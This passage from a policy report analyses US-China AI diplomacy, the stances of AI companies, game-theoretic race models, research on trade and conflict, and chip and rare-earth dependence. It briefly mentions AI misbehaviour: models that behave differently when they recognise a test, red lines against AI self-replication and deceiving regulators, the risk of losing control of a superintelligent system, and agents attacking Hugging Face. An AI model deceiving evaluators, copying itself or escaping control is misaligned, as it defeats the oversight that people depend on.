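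Other specialists doubt that the two governments are ready for anything like arms control. James Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, said at a Brookings event in October, covered by China Daily, that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and had too little data. He suggested standards and guidelines instead. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposed technical exchanges on problems such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

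### The companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Most of the experts in Forlini (2026), *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, did not expect Trump and Xi to take up the idea.

Amodei and Altman then addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei proposed starting with promises every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to check each other's commitments, then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which undercuts the common claim that competition leaves companies no choice.

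Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to want public favour and the power to set their own safety terms, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Roytburg notes that a few rich companies could meet extensive testing requirements most easily. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with Amodei and Altman in a television interview that week. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, his staff could not use closed American models for defence because of the models' safeguards, so they used an open Chinese model.

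Companies are also divided over chips. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against the Cotton bill, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic did not join the campaign. In May it had published a paper arguing that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the controls to come within months of American models. Anthropic's leaders support both a slowdown and tight limits on China's chips. These positions are consistent if one believes that the United States can safely slow down only while China cannot catch up.

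### Beijing's programme

Xi's call for human control is part of a wider programme. In Washington he also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's account in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control': Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*. Chinese policy documents usually pair safety with development, which here means the right of China and poorer countries to use and build the technology.

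China's fullest statement of its aims is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump released an American plan for winning the AI race. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI through better infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and help for developing countries. Its safety proposals include risk assessment, testing and common standards, with the United Nations as the main forum. It does not propose a cap on training or a way to inspect laboratories.

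Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the same day. China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The organisation gives Beijing a group of governments that share its complaint about export controls. Bilateral talks with Washington offer Beijing recognition as an equal. The Fudan University researchers read Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China is a peer.

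Beijing complains that Washington uses controls to hold back China's development. A June commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and accused some Americans of a "zero-sum mentality" for restricting chips, investment and cloud computing (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Beijing has also said that the bills in Congress would disrupt the world's semiconductor supply chains.

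It is less clear how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an older model, it required a share of the revenue and testing in the United States. The testing raised Chinese fears of tampering, and Beijing held up the purchases. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Fudan University researchers think China is unlikely to accept conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access. So a "chips for safety" deal might fail even if Congress allowed it, because the older chips Washington is willing to sell are not what Beijing most wants.

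### The debate inside China

Chinese officials do not argue in public as senators do, but outsiders can see some of their disagreement. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes a contest between security hawks, who want American chips only as a stopgap, and officials who want faster development. China's leading AI companies want the computing power those chips provide.

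Lee also reports that Chinese officials first dismissed the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools, keep them from China and leave its telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. This gives Beijing its own reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. Beijing also sees AI agents as an opportunity to leap ahead, and Lee expects it to write rules for them while speeding up their use.

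The Fudan University researchers cautiously favour a deal. They call the long-term prospects promising, but say the political and technical conditions for comprehensive cooperation "remain limited". They recommend narrow work on shared threats such as terrorism and financial cyberattacks. Their doubts are mostly about Washington, which they see as determined to stay dominant. Scholars at Chinese universities rarely criticise a dialogue that Xi has approved, so published work probably understates how many of them think the talks are pointless.

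### What the documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in policy documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 texts, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few legal scholars. Researchers who knew both languages read the texts line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation each discussed. Two of the researchers then graded the overlap on each topic. Overlap was "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

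| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
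| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on measures that would constrain hardly anyone and weak on controls over inputs, such as a cap on training.

Washington and Beijing could both report that they test AI models for chemical dangers and be measuring different things. A Chinese government think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed these as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Under Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to an attacker's ability to build a weapon, compared with what the internet already offers. Bessent's plan to compare evaluations would be useful just for exposing such differences.

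The study also drew on different kinds of sources for each country. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. Siddiqui and colleagues were therefore, in part, comparing what Chinese companies wrote with what a previous American administration wanted. They also did not formally measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages. Their results are a poor guide to what Trump would sign, though they provide a reasonable list of topics for a meeting.

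### Research that rivals could share

Sharing safety research can also help an opponent. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) name four dangers of joint work: it might make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw. They judge four kinds of work against these dangers, drawing on published research and their own expertise.

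They found that verification research and shared protocols carry less risk than joint evaluations or shared computing infrastructure. A method for proving how much compute a training run used, for instance, does not improve the model. A partner could still build a way to cheat into the method, so they suggest developing such methods in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an "AI incident", which the new incident channel lacks.

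Evaluations are harder because a good test of a dangerous ability must elicit the model's best performance, and the techniques for this can also make the model more useful to an attacker. This complicates the proposals of Bessent and Singer, who both want to begin with testing. Singer would manage the danger by keeping some things secret, including methods for making models disclose sensitive data and specialist knowledge of biology. Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by risk but did not compare their benefits, which could be larger for testing than for protocols, and they do not advise against cooperation on evaluations.

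### Unofficial dialogue and public opinion

Some of the boldest joint statements have come from track two dialogue, in which scholars, former officials or companies meet without representing their governments. The best known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. In 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They also drew up red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators. Participants discussed verification at a later meeting in Venice.

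The Chinese signatories have included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who has led a government advisory committee on AI governance, so Chinese officials have probably heard the arguments. But scientists who worry about extreme risks are the most likely to attend, and none of them can make commitments for a government. The statements are good evidence that experts from both countries can agree on a text, but little evidence about whether Xi or Trump would accept the red lines.

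Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the general population, which may widen the gap. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Neither question was about a US–China agreement, and Americans who support safety rules at home may still oppose the same rules in an agreement if China is likely to cheat. Trump has more to fear from Congress than from voters if he signs a modest agreement. Public enthusiasm for AI in China gives the leadership little reason to slow its development, though Xi does not face an election over it.

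### Suspicions on both sides

American sceptics suspect that Beijing talks about safety to look responsible and to get chips. Some evidence supports this suspicion. Roytburg points out that Xi's words in Washington closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. China signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023 but did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

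But tactics alone cannot explain what China does when it isn't addressing foreigners. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations because these could be tactical, and still found concern about malware and stolen model weights in texts written for Chinese readers. Since then, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has built its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Beijing's worry about misuse is probably real, particularly where Chinese networks are the target. There is much less evidence that it would accept limits on its own AI development.

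Beijing suspects that American talk of safety serves to preserve the American lead. Bessent comes close to saying so, and Washington has kept Mythos 5 from foreign users. Yet the Americans most concerned about safety, such as Amodei and Altman, are asking for limits on their own companies, and Trump, who cares most about the lead, rejects such limits. By itself, a slowdown at the frontier would help China catch up. It would protect the American lead only if combined with tight chip controls, so Beijing has the most reason to be suspicious when the same people propose both.

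Each government could ease the other's doubts by giving up an advantage. Beijing could hold back the weights of a dangerous model without asking for chips in return. Washington could help China defend itself. In DigiChina, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggests that Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A model that finds flaws in software is harder to share because it can help an attacker as readily as a defender. Washington could instead send China a list of the flaws and keep the model to itself.

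## The economic argument for cooperation and the evidence on trade and conflict

Gestures like these require some trust, but economic interdependence might restrain even two governments that don't trust each other. Whether it is strong enough to support limits on AI depends on how much trade is at stake and on what each government thinks it could gain by racing ahead.

### Trade as a reason for restraint

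The argument has three steps:

1. The United States and China both profit from trading with each other, and neither could quickly replace the other.
2. A hostile race to build more capable AI endangers that trade.
3. Each government therefore has a reason to accept limits on AI, provided the other does too.

The claim about mutual profit has many defenders. Qiyuan Xu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, describes a relationship of "mutually assured economic pain". In *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, Xu (2026) argues that a government that tried to cripple the other economy would also harm its own firms, consumers and financial markets. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) think that American control of chip technology and Chinese control of rare earths now restrain both sides, though they expect only several years of "unstable stability". Xu is writing about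 peace in general, and Natalucci and Rebucci about whether the two economies will separate further. None of them argues that this mutual dependence should lead to limits on AI.

The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman applies the argument to AI in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), which relies heavily on conversations with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Friedman expects almost every product, from cars to artificial hips, to contain AI that constantly collects data. Americans would then distrust Chinese goods in general for the reasons many of them already distrust TikTok. Without shared rules, Friedman writes, "the only item China will dare buy from America will be soybeans", and Americans will buy only soy sauce in return. He proposes a "trust adjudicator", software in every AI device that would check each action against national laws and,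 where no law applies, against widely shared moral principles. Countries that refused to install it would lose access to the market.

This is a better argument for product standards than for limits on frontier AI. A Chinese car could pass every software test while a Chinese laboratory trained AI models without restriction. Importing countries can also protect themselves without an agreement, as the United States did in January 2025 when it banned Chinese software from internet-connected cars.

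After trade talks led the US and China to cut their tariffs in May 2025, an article in the South China Morning Post argued that the two governments should try the same approach with AI safety. But a tariff cut carries little risk, because each government can see at once whether the other has kept its word and can restore its own tariff within days.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI race endangers trade. The two countries have competed over AI for years while continuing to trade. A country that races loses its trade only if the other government decides to cut it off. The argument therefore holds only if a government would make trade conditional on restraint in AI and accept the losses from enforcing that condition. Neither government's September statement on AI contains such a condition.

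### A worked example

Suppose each government chooses once between restraint and racing. The numbers below are invented, and show how much each outcome is worth, first to the United States and then to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. By racing, it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

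Trade adds a possible penalty for racing alone. If one country does so, the other discovers it with probability *p* and stops trade worth *L* to the racer. The average payoff from racing alone is then 4 − *pL*. When one country shows restraint, restraint is the other's best reply only if *pL* exceeds 1. If the trade is worth 2, for example, the chance of discovery must be greater than one in two.

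Mutual racing remains stable even so, because a government that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Trade can help preserve an agreement that both sides already trust, but it does not end a race that has begun. If the race had also destroyed their trade, both would be worse off, but neither could restore trade by stopping alone.

The gain from racing alone matters even more. If it is 10, *pL* must exceed 7. Trade worth 2 would then not deter cheating even with perfect inspections, and trade worth 8 would deter it only if the other side caught it about nine times in ten. Someone who expects AI to bring steady commercial gains can therefore reasonably think that trade will keep governments to an agreement, but someone who expects AI to permanently decide the balance of power should not.

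The example also assumes that the injured country will cut off trade, even though doing so would hurt its own companies. Suppose Washington detects Chinese cheating 80 per cent of the time but decides in half of those cases that punishment is too expensive. With trade worth 2, the expected penalty falls from 1.6 to 0.8, which is too little to deter cheating. Deep interdependence therefore increases the potential penalty for cheating but makes the threat to impose it less credible.

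Restraint also has an economic cost. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. A country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth that the same models might produce. If this loss lowers the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, *pL* must exceed 2 instead of 1.

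Goldstein and Salib therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" and propose that the two governments jointly run the best laboratory in the world. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's model and roughly half of the compute for running it. This would preserve the benefits of AI, but it would require a large concession from Washington, since the United States has far more compute than China.

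### When AI itself is the danger

The payoffs change if AI could cause a disaster that would hurt both countries. If one country racing alone creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 20, each loses 2 on average. With the original numbers, which leave out trade, racing alone then yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat.

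If a government expects its rival to race, its best choice depends on how much danger it would add by racing too. If the chance of disaster stays at 10 per cent, racing has a value of −1 and holding back has a value of −2, so both race. If a second racer doubles the chance to 20 per cent, the value of racing falls to −3, and each government should stop even if the other does not.

Unlike a trade penalty, a disaster harms a country that cheats by racing ahead even if no one detects the cheating, so less inspection is needed. But the danger restrains only a government that believes in it.

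*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

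If *n* teams compete and none knows how capable any of them is, itself included, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so a disaster follows half the time. With five teams the figure is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether, but only while they remain ignorant. For two teams and a *µ* of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

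| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Trade might help by reducing enmity. A country that sells to its rival, buys from it and owns some of its companies would gain something from the rival's success. But the model doesn't include trade, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be.

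Its result on information complicates verifying an agreement by counting chips, because each side would also learn from the count how close the other was. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know about each other's capability and cannot make agreements. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped provides different, more reassuring information.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to build artificial superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. (Here the term means AI far beyond human ability, unlike the Trump administration's "super intelligence".) If that is true, the paper argues, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The owner might also lose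 control of a system able to defeat armies, or a few people in charge of it might overthrow their own government.

They illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. They call this a trust dilemma, since each government wants to hold back if it expects the other to. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint yields 10*q* on average and racing yields 1 + *q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

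That conclusion depends heavily on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to exceed one-half, and if it were worth more than 10, the governments would face a prisoner's dilemma again. They describe such a case, in which an American government would go ahead with superintelligence if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if the United States held back.

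Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach a similar view by considering the benefits of AI. They compare the competition to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, so nobody gains by deserting. They reason that one country's use of a model does not prevent another from using it. This is true of a model that designs drugs or translates documents, but not of a military lead, which lasts only until the rival catches up.

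The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when each of these situations would arise. Two countries choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The paper varies the leader's head start, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about the technology and the harm from losing control. Both countries pause if that harm is great enough and race if it is small. In between, both may pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard keeps going. Pausing is hardest when the two are nearly level, and it becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller.

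This is discouraging for the United States and China, whose best public models are only months apart. Trade might make a pause easier if the loser of the race could still buy the winner's technology, but export controls restrict such purchases. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They expect it to grow as fear of AI spreads, and cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. However, Trump, whose view matters more than the public's, has rejected new limits.

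The US and Chinese governments may understand their competition differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals can disagree about who is ahead. They also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, Washington could be racing because it wrongly expects Beijing to race.

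### Does trade prevent war?

Researchers have studied for decades whether countries that trade more fight less. Most compare pairs of countries year by year, using records of militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as wars. They have not tested the related question of whether trade leads to agreements on AI, because there are too few such agreements to study.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that trade reduces conflict. For each pair of countries, they calculated each country's trade with the other as a share of its GDP and used the lower share, on the theory that the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. In a 1997 article covering 1950 to 1985, they found that pairs that traded more had fewer disputes, after allowing for democracy, alliances, shared borders and military strength. In their book *Triangulating Peace* (2001), they extended the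 data back to the 1880s and found that a rise of one standard deviation in trade dependence cut the yearly risk of a dispute by more than 40 per cent.

Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 1996 article on the years 1870 to 1938. She found that low or moderate interdependence went with fewer disputes, extensive interdependence went with more, and economic ties had no influence on whether countries went to war. Part of the disagreement comes from how interdependence is measured. Barbieri used the share of a country's foreign trade that was with one partner, so two countries that trade very little, but mostly with each other, score high on her measure and low on Oneal and Russett's.

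Using data from 1950 to 1992, Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that open financial markets, economic development and similar foreign policy interests explained peace better than trade did, and that trade had little separate effect once he included them. He argued that when markets are open, investors pull their money out if a leader makes threats, so a leader who keeps threatening shows that he means it. His opponent can then make concessions before anyone fights. This signal would work poorly for Beijing, which restricts the movement of capital into and out of China.

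Trade with other countries may also weaken the incentive to keep the peace. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) studied military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They found that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, but trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, because a country with many suppliers loses less by fighting one of them. According to a VoxEU column on the research, the overall growth of trade since 1970 raised the probability of conflict by around 20 per cent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

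That figure doesn't apply to two countries on opposite sides of the Pacific, but the mechanism might. When American tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, many companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico or Taiwan instead, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Each new supplier reduces the economic damage a rupture with China would cause. But not everyone accepts the result. A research brief from the Cato Institute contrasts it with other findings that openness to the world reduces conflict, perhaps because firms prefer to deal with peaceful countries.

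A problem for all these studies is that peace also causes trade, because companies avoid investing in a country that theirs may soon fight. Martin and colleagues addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that should affect trade but not directly affect conflict. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects in both directions at once and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade did reduce conflict once they properly accounted for distance and the size of countries.

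On balance, trade between two countries probably makes them somewhat less likely to fight. This effect is an average over many pairs of countries, most of them much weaker than the United States and China, and it is too small and inconsistent for any country to rely on for its security.

### The test of 1914

The First World War is the best-known case of trade failing to keep the peace. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because banks and businesses in different countries depended so heavily on each other's credit that a victor who plundered his enemy would ruin himself. Britain was then the largest buyer of German exports, but the two countries went to war in 1914.

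Angell was right that war would ruin the winners as well as the losers, and he had not said it was impossible. But many readers concluded from his book that governments would foresee this ruin and therefore keep the peace, and the events of 1914 refute that claim. The prospect of large trade losses did not deter German leaders in July 1914. They worried more that Russia's growing army would soon be too strong to resist, and some thought it better to fight then than to wait. Some American supporters of an AI race have the same fear about China.

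Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu partly defend the trade argument. They point out that the First World War began with Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties than Britain, France and Germany. The more interdependent powers had settled earlier crises, including two over Morocco, without fighting. The difference in economic ties may explain why the war started in the Balkans. But trade between the large economies could not keep them out of a conflict that began elsewhere. Similarly, the United States and China could be drawn into a conflict over Taiwan whatever they had agreed about AI.

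### Dependence as power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) showed that trade can make a country vulnerable as well as rich, using Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe as its main example. Germany and Bulgaria both gained from their trade, but only Germany could threaten to end it. By the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports.

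Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguished sensitivity, which is how much a country suffers at first when a partner cuts it off, from vulnerability, which is how much it still suffers after it has adjusted. The partner's lasting bargaining power comes from the country's vulnerability. For example, a country that loses a supplier of toys may feel the loss immediately but find another within months, while one that loses its only source of a refined metal may have to wait years for a new plant.

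If dependence were asymmetric, *L* in the worked example would differ between the two countries. If trade were worth 5 to one and 0.5 to the other, an agreement would restrain the first but not the second, even with perfect detection. The less dependent country could also demand better terms. Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy* describes China's rare-earth restrictions as an asymmetric weapon because they cost China little and do great damage to American industry.

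Dale Copeland argued in work published in 1996 and 2015 that a dependent country is peaceful if it expects trade to continue and dangerous if it expects trade to end. Japan, for example, bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut it off in the summer of 1941. Japan still depended on that oil but no longer expected to be able to buy it. Its leaders could see their reserves running down, and in December they attacked.

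Copeland's theory means that *L* should include only the trade a government still expects to have. Suppose this trade is worth 0.5 a year and the chance of detection is 60 per cent. If a government expects another ten years of trade, the expected penalty for cheating is 3. If it expects only two, the penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain from cheating. Both governments are working to shorten that period. After the truce of October 2025, The Wire China (2025) reported that they were "in a rush" to ease the economic hold they had over each other. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, think stability between them depends on mutual vulnerability. If so, each country's efforts to protect itself will weaken the other's reason to keep a bargain.

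Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that governments care about how their gains compare with their partners', as well as about the gains themselves. He expressed a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how sensitive the state is to the difference. Grieco tested the idea on trade rules that the United States and the European Community had negotiated in the 1970s. He found that the Europeans resisted some rules because they expected the Americans to gain more, even though the two were allies.

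In the worked example, setting *k* at 0.5 raises the value of racing alone from 4 to 6, because the racer also values being ahead. Mutual restraint is still worth 3. If cutting trade hurts both countries equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged, *pL* must exceed 3 instead of 1.

The size of *k* depends on the circumstances. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states care about relative gains when a rival could turn its gains into military force. Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that such concerns weaken as more countries take part, since losing ground to one partner matters less when there are several others. Both conditions raise *k* for AI, which has obvious military uses and only two leading countries. The case against an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to greatly increase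 a state's power.

The most recent of these criticisms concerns networks. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that a few hubs handle much of the world's finance and data. A government with legal authority over a hub can spy on the traffic that passes through it or cut off an opponent's access. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to transfer money, disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure. Most of Iran's trading partners had no quarrel with it, but their banks could no longer easily send payments there.

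American chip controls and Chinese rare-earth controls work similarly, and both weaken the case that trade builds trust. A government that has suffered one cut-off will expect another and look for new suppliers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest over chips and models has also impeded work on an international framework for safe AI. Xu accepts part of this criticism. He writes that Russia's gas trade with Europe failed to prevent the invasion of Ukraine because the dependence was concentrated in one sector, lopsided and easy to use as a weapon. He concludes that the United States and China need a more balanced relationship. But a government that can hurt its rival by cutting off supplies has little reason to give up that advantage for the sake of balance.

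### From war to technology

Research on trade and war supports the economic argument in one respect. Oneal and Russett, and later Martin and colleagues, found less conflict between close trading partners, which would be hard to explain if leaders never counted lost trade as a cost. Officials who weigh trade before using military force might also weigh it before breaking an agreement on AI.

But invading a country is very different from training a forbidden model. Nobody can hide an invasion, so *p* is close to 1 in a war, whereas a laboratory might exceed a limit on training for months before anyone outside noticed. War also stops trade almost automatically, through blockades, sanctions and the withdrawal of insurance, but a breach of an AI agreement would stop trade only if a government chose to act. The country that broke the agreement would also earn money from a better model, while a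 war costs money from its first day.

Peace is also a much lower standard than an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In a data set of wars and disputes, their relationship would count as a success. Even if trade kept the United States and China from fighting, they could still race to build dangerous AI.

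Rivals can also agree on limits without much trade. Washington and Moscow signed several arms control treaties when they bought little from each other. According to an essay published by CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, the thin economic relationship made their diplomacy less stable, but they could still treat cooperation on some issues as too important to let fail. For an agreement on AI, a government's fear of the technology may matter more than its trade balance. A closer test of the economic argument would be a case in which a country changed how it used or developed a technology because a trading partner threatened it with tariffs or sanctions.

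## Chips and rare earths in 2025 and 2026

The trade war that Trump began in 2025 comes close to such a case. Several times over the next 20 months, one government relaxed its restrictions on technology because the other had cut off, or threatened to cut off, something its companies needed. But these concessions only changed what each country would sell, not how either government develops AI.

### How much each country depends on the other

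The United States and China trade much less than they did in 2024, but each still relies on the other for a few goods it cannot get enough of elsewhere. The figures below come from customs data, the International Energy Agency and company accounts.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| American imports of goods from China | $439 billion in 2024, $308 billion in 2025 |
| American exports of goods to China | $143 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 |
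| China's share of the refining of rare earths for magnets, 2024 | 91% |
| China's share of rare-earth magnet production, 2024 | 94% |
| Chinese imports of chips, 2024 | $385 billion |
| China's share of Nvidia's revenue, year to January 2025 | 13% |
| China's share of revenue at Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools, year to October 2024 | 37% |
| China's share of Apple's revenue, year to September 2025 | 15% |

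The two economies have separated less than the fall in trade suggests. By October 2025 the American trade deficit with Taiwan, at $15.7 billion, was larger than the $13.7 billion deficit with China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In July 2026 Americans bought a record $25.7 billion of goods from Taiwan and a record $26.4 billion from Vietnam, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). Each figure is about as much as they bought from China in an average month of 2025. But Vietnamese factories assemble many of their exports from Chinese parts, so a rupture with China would still stop some of the goods from Vietnam.

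The value of a product is also a poor guide to the damage its loss would do. The United States spent only about $170 million on imported rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of what it spent on Chinese goods. Manufacturers need these metals for the small, strong magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives, and a car factory can stop for lack of a part that costs a few dollars. Rare earths are fairly common but hard to refine, because they are chemically so alike that separating them takes hundreds of steps. Chinese companies have spent decades learning to do it cheaply.

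China spends more on imported chips than on imported crude oil, though many of the chips are re-exported in phones and computers. China depends most heavily on foreign suppliers for advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. This is one reason Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce far less compute than Nvidia in 2026.

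Both countries rely on Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A war or blockade there would halt most production of Nvidia's AI chips. TSMC began making some of them at its Arizona factory in October 2025, but it still sends them to Taiwan for packaging. China buys more chips from Taiwan than from anywhere else, but in AI it has less to lose than the United States, because in November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

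### Tariffs and magnets, April to July 2025

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, in addition to the 20 per cent he had imposed since February. China matched it two days later. Within ten days of the announcement, the two governments raised their new tariffs to 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American ones. American importers and Chinese exporters bore the cost almost at once, and China's exports to the United States in May were about a third lower than a year earlier.

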